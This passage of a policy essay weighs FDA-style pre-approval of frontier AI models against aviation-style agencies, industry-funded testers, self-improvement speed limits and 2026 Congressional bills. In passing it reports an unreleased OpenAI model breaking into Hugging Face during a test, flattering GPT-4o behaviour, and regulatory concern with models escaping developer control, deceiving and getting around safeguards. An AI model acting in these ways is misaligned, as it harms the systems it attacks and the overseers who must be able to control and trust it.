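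Broadband Breakfast points out that the framework also leaves "AI company" undefined. OpenAI would need a charter, but it is less clear whether a hospital group that adapts a downloaded model for its doctors would need one, or whether a large retailer with its own chatbot would have to ask Congress. The billion-dollar threshold is based on a company's value, which is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A small company that fine-tuned a powerful open model for hacking would go to the Charter Authority, while a much larger company with a harmless product would have to wait for a vote in Congress.

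Much of the plan has little to do with whether a model is safe. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. They would have to stay out of search and social media, give board seats to a union representative and a public-interest advocate, and pay for copyrighted material. Jayapal considers these parts inseparable from safety because she thinks concentrated ownership and the pursuit of profit cause the harms. Someone who wants only a release test could support the isolated testing without the rest.

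On 1 December, Jayapal confirmed that the separation would require Amazon Web Services to sell either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems, according to Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*. Amazon's headquarters are in her district.

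## The case against an approval agency

Many opponents of an approval agency agree that frontier models can be dangerous. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, calls the worries about Mythos's hacking skills legitimate but thinks requiring government approval would be the wrong response. Critics like him expect an agency to do more harm than it prevents, and much of their evidence concerns the FDA.

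### Medicines that came late or never

Critics of the FDA complain of a "drug lag", in which Americans get new medicines late or never. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who have opposed AI licensing since 2023, give the example of propranolol, a heart drug, in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (Out of Control). The FDA approved the drug in 1968, three years after it reached Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. Thierer and Chilson cite estimates that this and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year.

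The FDA has reasons to be slow. If it approves a drug that kills people, newspapers report the deaths and blame the agency. If it delays a drug that would have saved people, their families rarely learn that the delay mattered. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) uses the phrase "invisible graveyard" for these deaths. An AI regulator would probably face the same pressure, because the public would notice an AI-assisted attack more easily than a discovery that nobody made.

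The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He first estimated how many new drugs companies would have introduced if Congress had not required proof of effectiveness in 1962. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he related the number of new drugs each year to the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. He projected this relationship past 1962 and got about 41 new drugs a year, not counting copies and new combinations of old ones, while the actual average was 16.

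This fall in new drugs would not matter if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated advertising had fooled buyers before 1962, they would have stopped buying the new drugs after trying them, but sales mostly held up. Hospitals, which have expert buyers, adopted the drugs more slowly, but within four years the drugs had about the same market share there as elsewhere. He concluded that the law had kept out good and bad drugs alike, much as a quota would have.

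| Yearly effect on patients, as of 1970 | Peltzman's estimate |
|---|---|
| Value of drugs that never reached the market | Loss of $300–400 million |
| Less money wasted on ineffective drugs | Gain of less than $75 million |
| Higher prices because of weaker competition | Loss of about $50 million |

Peltzman compared the net effect to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

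A comparison with Britain supports Peltzman. The United States got 13 percent more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many in 1966–71, so a worldwide shortage of ideas can't explain the whole fall. One of his own tables is less favourable to his case, because it shows the share of doubtful drugs halving, as the law's supporters would have hoped. Reviewers at the American Medical Association had doubts about the value of 16 of the 80 drugs they assessed from 1960–62, and 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. Peltzman thought the difference might be due to chance, and that the money involved was small in any case.

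Peltzman's result also concerns a different rule from most proposals for AI. The FDA kept thalidomide off the market under the older law, which required only evidence of safety, and companies still introduced about 40 new drugs a year. An AI agency that judged only safety would be closer to that system, which Peltzman thought was better for patients. An agency that also required evidence of benefits, as the AI Now Institute would like, would be closer to the one he criticised.

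Critics have since added other comparisons. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) compares the United States with other countries. It also compares drugs prescribed for their approved use with drugs prescribed "off-label" in the same market, for uses the FDA has not reviewed. The off-label comparison is clever, but those drugs have already passed the FDA's safety test for some other use, so even a good off-label record is a poor guide to a market with no approval at all.

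The best recent evidence for faster approval comes from the pandemic. According to *Peltzman Revisited*, a later economic study, accelerated vaccine approval in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". But companies still had to satisfy the FDA, so the example supports a fast agency at least as much as it supports having none.

Other evidence in the 2026 debate is weak. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) criticizes the FDA for approving 46 new drugs in 2025, four fewer than the year before, although the number in testing had risen from about 11,000 before the pandemic to more than 14,000 from 2022 onward. But many drugs that entered trials in 2022 would still have been in trials in 2025, and a difference of four approvals could easily be due to chance.

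### Too strict for some diseases, too lenient for others

A regulator can err by approving a bad product (a Type I error) or rejecting a good one (a Type II error). The FDA normally applies the same 2.5 percent threshold for Type I errors to every disease.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the standard of evidence that would minimize total harm to patients during and after a trial. They used data on the burden of each disease to decide how much harm each mistake does. A patient dying of pancreatic cancer loses little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing a good one, so the agency should accept weaker evidence for drugs that treat it. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in a paper of the same title, later revised some of the figures.

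| Disease | Best chance of passing a useless drug | FDA's 2.5 percent is |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9–27.8% | Much too strict |
| Cirrhosis of the liver (2015 estimate) | 16.6% | Much too strict |
| Hypertensive heart disease (2015 estimate) | 8.1% | Too strict |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2–1.5% | Too lenient |

FEE welcomed the 2015 study as support for the view that the FDA is too cautious. The study supports that view for the deadliest diseases, but its prostate cancer result suggests the FDA is not cautious enough.

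An AI agency would find it harder to vary its standard like this, because the same model serves a cancer researcher and someone trying to make a toxin. But it could approve a restricted version for the public and a stronger one for vetted users.

### When holding a model back is right

The same reasoning gives a rule for a single model. Let *p* be the probability that the model is harmful and *H* the harm it would do if it were. Let *B* be the benefit that people lose if the agency holds back a harmless model. Releasing the model does *pH* of harm on average, and holding it back costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Holding it back is therefore right when

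*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of being harmful and would provide $1 billion in benefits if it is harmless. Holding it back costs 0.99 × $1 billion, or $990 million on average. Blocking its release is worthwhile only if the harm would exceed $990 million ÷ 0.01 = $99 billion. If the model could do at most $50 billion of damage, the agency should let the company release it. A regulator that refused every model with a 1 percent chance of serious harm would often make the public worse off.

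*B* is smaller than it first appears, because people can keep using the old model while an agency reviews the new one. They lose only the improvement, and only until the review ends. But a review prevents harm only if it finds the fault. If the agency catches half of the harmful models, its reviews prevent only half of the expected harm, and the break-even harm doubles to $198 billion.

The answer also depends on which mistakes people can undo:

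| Situation | Break-even harm |
|---|---|
| Both the harm and the lost benefit are permanent | $99 billion |
| The developer can withdraw the model after a tenth of the harm | $990 billion |
| The harm is permanent, but people still get nine-tenths of the benefit after the delay | $9.9 billion |

OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o was close to the second row, since the company could restore the old model within days. A dangerous model with published weights is closer to the third, because nobody can recall the copies, while an agency that waits can still approve the model later. Irreversible harm can therefore make the case for waiting 100 times stronger even if *p* stays the same. But delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a drug to be approved.

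The calculation is unreliable when the possible harm is very large. Suppose a model might help someone start an epidemic that kills a million people, and the government values preventing each death at $10 million. *H* is then $10 trillion, and waiting is right if *p* is above about 1 in 10,000. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely, so the decision depends largely on who has to prove their case.

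If *H* were unlimited, as some people would say of human extinction, the formula would forbid any model with the slightest chance of causing it. A fair calculation would also have to include the catastrophes that slower progress could contribute to. A writer in Law & Liberty argues that AI helped companies make COVID vaccines faster and may reduce other dangers, such as climate change or an asteroid strike.

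### What approval costs small companies

Thierer and Chilson argue in R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* that established companies would help write the first rules and gain by raising their rivals' costs. During a long review, a large developer can pay lawyers and rely on income from its existing products, but a start-up with one model may run out of money.

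Drug regulation gives this argument some support. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that tighter rules were a major reason drug development had become costlier and riskier, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. Peltzman doubted that the 1962 law was a disguised cartel, though, so the concentration was probably a side effect.

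Some critics suspect that AI companies want this side effect. A writer in Reason applied the theory of "bootleggers and Baptists" to Sam Altman's 2023 request for licensing. The name refers to bans on selling alcohol, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported for profit. Altman may have been sincere, but OpenAI could also have gained by helping to set standards for everyone else. By 2025 Altman opposed compulsory vetting, which suggests he no longer saw it as an advantage.

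David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has made the same accusation against Anthropic. In August 2026 he said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training spending.

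Such exemptions are the best answer to this objection. If only developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model need approval, a $20 million review won't determine whether a newcomer can compete. Delay would still hurt a newcomer that had borrowed heavily to train its first frontier model, so a fixed deadline for decisions would matter as much as the fee.

Kahn also defends regulation by pointing out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This shows that regulation and competition can coexist, but restaurants don't need an inspector's approval for each new dish.

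### Capture and political favours

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees. Thierer and Chilson think the risk is greatest at an agency that regulates a single industry, because the agency and the industry's established companies share an interest in avoiding disruption. The AI Now Institute, which is much friendlier to regulation, also worries about capture, and about "check-box certification" that would distract from enforcing existing laws.

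Private overseers are also vulnerable to capture. In a September 2026 post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of pretending that METR, which tests their models, is independent when it is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". He told both companies to slow down on their own if they were worried. Slowing down voluntarily would avoid creating an agency that could be captured, but a company that does so alone may lose customers to one that does not.

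Libertarian critics worry more about the White House than about the companies. The Cato Institute warned in May 2026 that pre-approval could become a "kill switch" over speech and innovation, according to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *AI Pre-Approval Proposal Could Hand Washington a Kill Switch* (2026). The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argues that a company earns nothing from a finished model until officials approve it, so an administration can demand concessions in return. Those concessions might benefit the public at first but the president later.

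Londoño (2026) wrote *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* for Cato after the government restricted Anthropic's models that summer, using export controls in a way nobody had expected. He still opposes FDA-style approval, which he expects to lead to regulatory capture and to be used to punish companies the administration dislikes. But he concedes that a system set up by Congress would have to give public reasons, allow appeals and stay within the powers Congress granted. The government's informal system had almost none of these protections, and he thinks it might be worse.

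This concession weakens the case against an agency, because the government can already interfere without one. Unlike Cato, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new expert agency in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. They cite legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than rules made by statute or ordinary agency procedure. Still, a president who can misuse export controls could also put loyalists in charge of an AI agency. A law could reduce this risk with fixed terms for the agency's leaders, published standards, and quick court appeals.

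### Models and free speech

Language models produce text, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most speech. It protects especially strongly against prior restraint, a requirement to get government permission before expressing something. Thierer and Chilson said in 2023 that "algorithms are speech", and they wrote in *Out of Control* that a drug-style process for tools that generate speech sounded like an unconstitutional prior restraint.

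A regulator could reply that it tests a model's abilities and ignores its opinions. Testing whether a model can break into a hospital's network, for example, has nothing to do with the model's politics. Rules on manipulation would be harder to defend. Google DeepMind's safety framework already covers harmful manipulation, and an official who had to decide when persuasion becomes manipulation could easily start judging the message.

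The burden of proof could be another problem. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to review films before their screening only if the censor bore the burden of proof, the censor decided quickly, and a court ruled promptly. Drug approval puts that burden on the applicant. If judges treated a model like a film, an agency might be unable to make developers prove their case, which is the feature its supporters value most. The objection would be much weaker if judges treated a model more like a machine that produces words.

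### Developers abroad

Sacks told Amodei that an approval agency would create "long queues" and handicap the United States, because China would not adopt the same constraints. Thierer and Chilson think developers would move to other countries if audits became too burdensome. A commentator in Fortune (2026) warned that if rules slowed only American companies, leadership would move abroad and AI would be no safer, but the commentator also thought that clear rules could increase trust and adoption.

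The James Madison Institute says that China's government has a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products may produce. Kahn adds that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than American ones. These facts show that a country can require permission and still have an AI industry, but they don't fully answer Sacks, because a Chinese developer could satisfy a censor with a model that was very good at hacking.

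How far a country would fall behind depends on the stage at which developers need permission. While an agency reviews one model before release, the developer's researchers can keep training the next. If every review took three months, the public would get each model three months late, but the delay would not grow. It would grow if developers needed the money and usage data from one release to build the next, as OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment implies. Requiring permission before training, as in *Certified Safe*, could slow the research itself and give a foreign rival more chance to catch up.

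A government worried about military competition could exempt models built for defence. Kahn mentions this option but thinks it is probably a bad idea, and points out that the United States won the Cold War with strict rules on nuclear material.

### Objections to any gate, and objections to a drug-style one

Any compulsory check before release causes some delay, costs money and gives officials leverage over companies. A national check applies only to companies that operate or sell in that country. Renaming the agency or replacing experiments with an inspection would not remove these problems. The free-speech objection is strongest against a government veto and much weaker against voluntary testing.

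Open models are a problem for any approval requirement. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* contrasts AI with radio frequencies, which governments can license because they are scarce. Anyone can copy an open model, so a government that licenses only the largest systems leaves out many that are "good enough". This argument is persuasive for everyday uses, but weaker for dangers that only the strongest models pose.

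Other objections apply mainly to an agency that copies the FDA closely. Thierer and Chilson note that companies update AI systems weekly or even daily. A company that needed new approval for every change, as a drug maker generally does for a new formulation, would spend most of its time waiting. An agency could approve a range of changes in advance and review only changes that might increase the danger. It could also leave out the FDA's requirement to prove benefit, which Peltzman blamed for the loss of new drugs.

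Thierer and Chilson's argument about expertise applies to any broad AI agency. They say that the risks of AI in transport, policing and music have little in common, and that existing agencies already know those fields. An agency for all uses of AI would become a small copy of the whole government. They are right about ordinary uses, but an agency limited to frontier models' help with weapons, cyberattacks and sabotage would need a narrower set of skills that no transport regulator has.

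AEI's *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy* argues that a government certificate could give the public a false sense of security, because developers cannot eliminate their own models' false answers. A private auditor's certificate could do the same. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examine whether disclosure, registration, auditing and licensing are feasible, and warn that lawyers may propose technically impossible rules.

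Requiring approval before release can also increase the danger from models that companies use internally. Helen Toner of Georgetown University, quoted in a news item published by Encode, said that many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use frontier models internally. Extra barriers to release would not reduce those risks, and they would lengthen the time in which a company has a powerful model that independent experts can't examine. An agency could avoid this by having its own testers examine a model as soon as staff start using it, before the company applies to release it.

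## The case for other kinds of overseer

Many people who want binding rules for frontier developers favor alternatives to an FDA-style regulator. Some prefer an agency like the one that certifies aircraft, or an industry-funded standards body. Others would have a judge decide whether to stop a model. The companies that the rules would bind have made the most detailed proposals.

### Amodei's aviation-style agency

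In 2025 Anthropic campaigned mainly for laws that would make developers publish their safety procedures and test results. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write stricter rules. The fixed lists of controls in Anthropic's own safety policy had already proved too rigid.

Mythos changed Amodei's mind, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) he asked for a regulator modelled on the FAA, the aviation agency. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or make the developer withdraw it after release.

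Amodei puts AI in the same class as cars, aircraft and drugs, but he criticizes how governments regulate drugs. He says a new medicine typically spends seven or eight years in the regulatory process, partly because regulators assume that most candidates don't work, and he expects AI to overload the system with good ones. So he wants faster approval for medicines that AI helps to discover, along with stricter rules for AI models. His proposed agency would not require proof that a model is useful. Peltzman blamed that kind of requirement for the loss of new drugs. The agency could act only on the four dangers, so it couldn't block a model for the political opinions in its output.

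The rules detailed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published alongside the essay, would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Heron, the imaginary model from *Certified Safe*'s process, took 2.6 × 10^26 operations, 26 times the limit. But if its developer, Alder, earned $100 million a year and spent $600 million on research, it would be exempt, however good Heron was at hacking. The exemption protects small companies from the cost of compliance, but it also lets a company below both financial limits release a dangerous model without an outside test. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests that a threshold based on abilities may make sense later.

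Covered developers would test their own models and publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law passing, each would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would read the unredacted report, examine the developer's most capable models, question the company and publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. In one version of the plan, a government agency would then read all this and could step in if it found one of four faults:

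- The developer had not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards working.

The agency could fine the developer or bar it from releasing further models until it corrected the fault. In extreme cases it could restrict a model already in use.

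Anthropic's framework is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under the framework, a developer could release a model without waiting for permission, and the agency would have to find a fault before it could intervene. This is closer to an audit backed by a regulator, and it doesn't meet Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation.

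One of Anthropic's suggested limits on the agency would weaken it further by barring it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. If the agency's scientists saw a danger that the evaluator had missed, they would have to argue that the evaluator had been unqualified or rushed. Anthropic offers this limit as one of several options for preventing heavy-handed regulation, and says governments could start with a lighter system and strengthen it as evaluators gain experience.

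The framework is better on the independence of evaluators. A developer that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on the quality of their reasoning and assign the best ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. A common industry fund or the government could pay them. Random assignment would probably do more for independence than the financial disclosures that Anthropic also recommends, because evaluators could be strict without risking future work.

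### A bill that only a judge could enforce

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill among lawmakers. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. This list does not include automated research, the fourth danger in the June framework.

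Evaluators would come from a registry kept by the Commerce Department. An evaluator that found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. No other department or official could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

Anthropic has an obvious reason to want this, since export controls cut customers off from two of its models for almost three weeks in June. Under the draft, officials would have to convince a judge, using a standard written by Congress. This would address much of Londoño's complaint about the government's informal system, which gave companies few ways to challenge a decision.

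The word "imminent" is probably a bigger obstacle than the thresholds, which critics mainly object to. Fifty deaths is a small number compared with the disasters people fear from AI. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model has a 1 percent chance of helping someone start an epidemic that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is 10,000, 200 times the bill's figure, but a judge could reasonably decide that a 1 percent chance is not an imminent threat.

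Anthropic's draft bill also reverses the burden of proof in drug law. Under it, the developers that could not rule out in 2025 that their models would help novices make biological weapons could still have released those models. The bill therefore serves more as protection against the worst emergencies and arbitrary officials than as a test every model has to pass.

Another weakness, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, is that AI companies could pay the evaluators. The draft allows this only if the payment doesn't depend on the result, but an evaluator that hopes for more work still has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic told reporters that the bill represents its June framework and called the policies "sensible". But that framework suggested random assignment and a common fund, which would be better protection than a ban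 on payment by result.

### Amodei's November plan and the speed limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further than he had in June, proposing five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the industry's overall pace.

The biggest change would come before release. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or let its own staff use one. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block training, internal use or public release. These rules would cover unreleased models such as the one that broke into Hugging Face.

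Under the November principles, the government could act against an "unacceptable risk to the public", a much lower bar than an imminent threat. An agency might therefore stop a model that a judge applying Anthropic's draft bill would have to allow. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent secret or arbitrary decisions, but not for court approval.

Amodei's speed limit would stop a company from immediately using a much stronger new model to build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, except for safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would give people time to study each model before the model is used to speed up research.

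How much a wait delays researchers depends on how much the new model would help them. Suppose they would work *m* times as fast with the new model as with the old one. In a wait of *T* days, they do work that would take *T*/*m* days with the new model, so the wait delays them by *T* − *T*/*m* = *T*(1 − 1/*m*) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
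|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule burdens developers little while AI adds little to research and most in the runaway case that worries Amodei, which is a good feature in a safety rule. But the law would have to define "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could try to stay below that threshold. If the wait applied to a gain of 20 percent, two successive models that each improved by 10 percent would together gain 21 percent without triggering it. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

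The table also shows why people worry about China. At a threefold speed-up, a company that waited 90 days for each of two models a year would lose 120 days. Amodei thinks American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He would protect the lead by blocking sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cutting off its remote access to data centres, and guarding models against theft. The speed limit would therefore be much riskier without the export controls, which Congress would also have to pass and officials enforce.

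Critics who want stricter rules call the plan too weak. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei replies that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain that belief. A ban would also need a workable definition of the AI it prohibits. According to its summary, the Sanders and Casar bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance, and a court would struggle to decide which models do.

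Thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that it is strong enough. The large developers already test their models and use outside testers, so a law requiring tests changes little unless bad results have consequences. A company could also write a risk report that met the rules and revealed nothing. Thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Amodei's answer to the first objection is the power to block a model. The second is harder to answer. Evaluators inside the company are probably the best remedy, since they can compare the report with what they see, provided that companies give them the access they promised.

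### A standards body that the industry pays for

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a rival design in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's markets regulator.

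The new body would write the tests and run them with federal agencies and the national laboratories. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on its board. Companies would provide most of its funding, which would have to cover excellent researchers and enough computing power to test large models. At first, developers would voluntarily hand over their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

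Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a changing set of benchmarks, while Anthropic's framework uses computation and money. His definition would catch a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous, and it would exempt start-ups only while their models stayed behind the frontier. However, a regulator can't know a model's scores before it is trained. Anthropic's threshold suits rules that begin before training, because a regulator can tell from the plan alone whether a training run will be covered.

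The tests would cover hacking, biological threats, attempts to get around safeguards, and signs of deception. The body would initially write them in consultation with the developers. A company that knows a test can train its model to do well on it, so Hassabis wants the body eventually to write its own secret tests. It could replace outdated tests about every three months, much faster than an agency normally changes a regulation. Industry money would also let the body compete with AI companies for staff, which would help with the shortage of government experts.

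According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei and Hassabis disagree mainly about whether the government alone should have the final say. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a model from the day the agency opens, while Hassabis wants to start with voluntary tests. Starting with voluntary tests makes sense if the tests are still unreliable, since a bad compulsory test would hold back good models and pass dangerous ones. But Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had become reliable, or what score would count as passing. Until someone decided, the developer most in need of a review could skip it.

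The body would also mainly review models that are about to go on sale. Hassabis would encourage developers to keep strong internal security and vet important staff, but the review would not cover developers' internal use of their models. He would let the body coordinate a slowdown among developers if the situation became serious.

Allowing thirty days to test each model could put a heavy load on the testers. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November 2026. If the body had taken the full period for each, it would have been examining several Google models at once while other companies' models waited. A shorter check for models that differ only slightly would help, provided the body could tell how much they differed.

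The White House was soon considering something similar. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, notes that three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported on a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. According to *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a Chinese-language account of that report by 杨, the industry would pay for an independent regulator that answered to the SEC, and technology and financial companies would help set its standards. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the proposal. Companies had complained that the government's restrictions on their models that summer were inconsistent and opaque.

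The Treasury plan was less specific than Hassabis's proposal. It was unclear what the body would test or what the SEC would do, and a markets regulator has no obvious expertise in biological weapons. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks that such a body could be reasonable, but that choosing the type of institution was never the hard part. This applies to Amodei's agency too, because any tester needs a standard, and neither Amodei nor Hassabis has said exactly how much risk is too much.

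Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis wanted the body to open before the end of the year and had received "very positive" signals from the administration. There seems to have been no public decision on the Treasury plan since July. In September President Trump and the companies signed the voluntary accord, under which each company arranges its own outside audit, so a common tester looks very unlikely to open by the end of December.

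### Companies writing their own rules

Critics on the left and the right suspect that the companies are designing rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said that Amodei's plan would let established companies write the rules and then shut out newcomers. He also complained that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who would hold the kill switch. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) repeats Thierer and Chilson's objection that licensing rules favour large firms.

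The wording of the companies' proposals somewhat supports this suspicion. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined federal rules that OpenAI had proposed in June and found that OpenAI had specified the parts that could take effect quickly, above all the overriding of state laws, much more fully than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors on which the rest depended. A company would benefit at once from the end of state rules, but its federal duties would not apply until someone had worked out the details.

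Anthropic took a tougher position in June, when it said that Congress should not override state laws without a federal system at least as strong as its own proposals, and that obeying the federal rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. In November Amodei repeated that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can build on. But Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Although these overrides may fit the narrow exceptions in the June framework, they would still replace state rules with a system under which the government could rarely stop a model.

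It would be unfair to dismiss a proposal just because a company wrote it. Developers know what a test involves, and Amodei's plan would cost his own company money. The speed limit would bind Anthropic too, and Claude already writes more than 80 percent of the code that goes into the company's systems. One critic nevertheless suggested that Amodei wanted the government to stop self-improving AI because Google might get there first. President Trump saw the companies' requests as contrary to their interests. In a post quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), he asked when industry leaders had ever called for rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

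It is better to judge each proposal by what its proposer would have to give up. Hassabis's review would delay each Google release by up to a month but would not restrict the company's internal research. Amodei's November plan would restrict research, which matters more to a company in a close race. Anthropic's draft bill would restrict Anthropic the least, because the government could intervene only in an emergency.

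### The bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the main bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July with several colleagues. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. A new under secretary of commerce would license the organisations that assess the companies. According to WLRN, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

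Like Anthropic's draft, the bill uses the word "imminent", but it lets the commerce secretary act without first going to a judge. This is faster, and it gives more power to an official whom the president can dismiss. Because the secretary could suspend development, the bill should allow action against a dangerous model before its release.

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft that would have overridden state rules for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The act as introduced would still bar states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws that protect people less than the bill does, according to Broadband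 Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A week later there was still no text for the revised bill.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would leave states free to go further. In July, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials, and could fine a company up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

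Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents outside structured testing. OpenAI's model was unreleased, and the break-in began during a test. The fine may also be too small, since a model earning $1 billion a month would bring in about $33 million a day.

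In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. Some advocates outside the companies would focus on audits. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants them for every frontier developer, and its policy director, Nat Purser, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). Audits can examine how a company works all year round, including its internal use of models, and they don't require a new power to block releases. But an audit alone can't stop a company that ignores a bad report.

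| Design | Who tests | What would justify stopping a model | Who could stop it | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator | A faulty evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | An agency, or a court at its request | In risk reports |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators on a Commerce Department registry | An imminent threat above the bill's damage or casualty limits | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Apparently covered |
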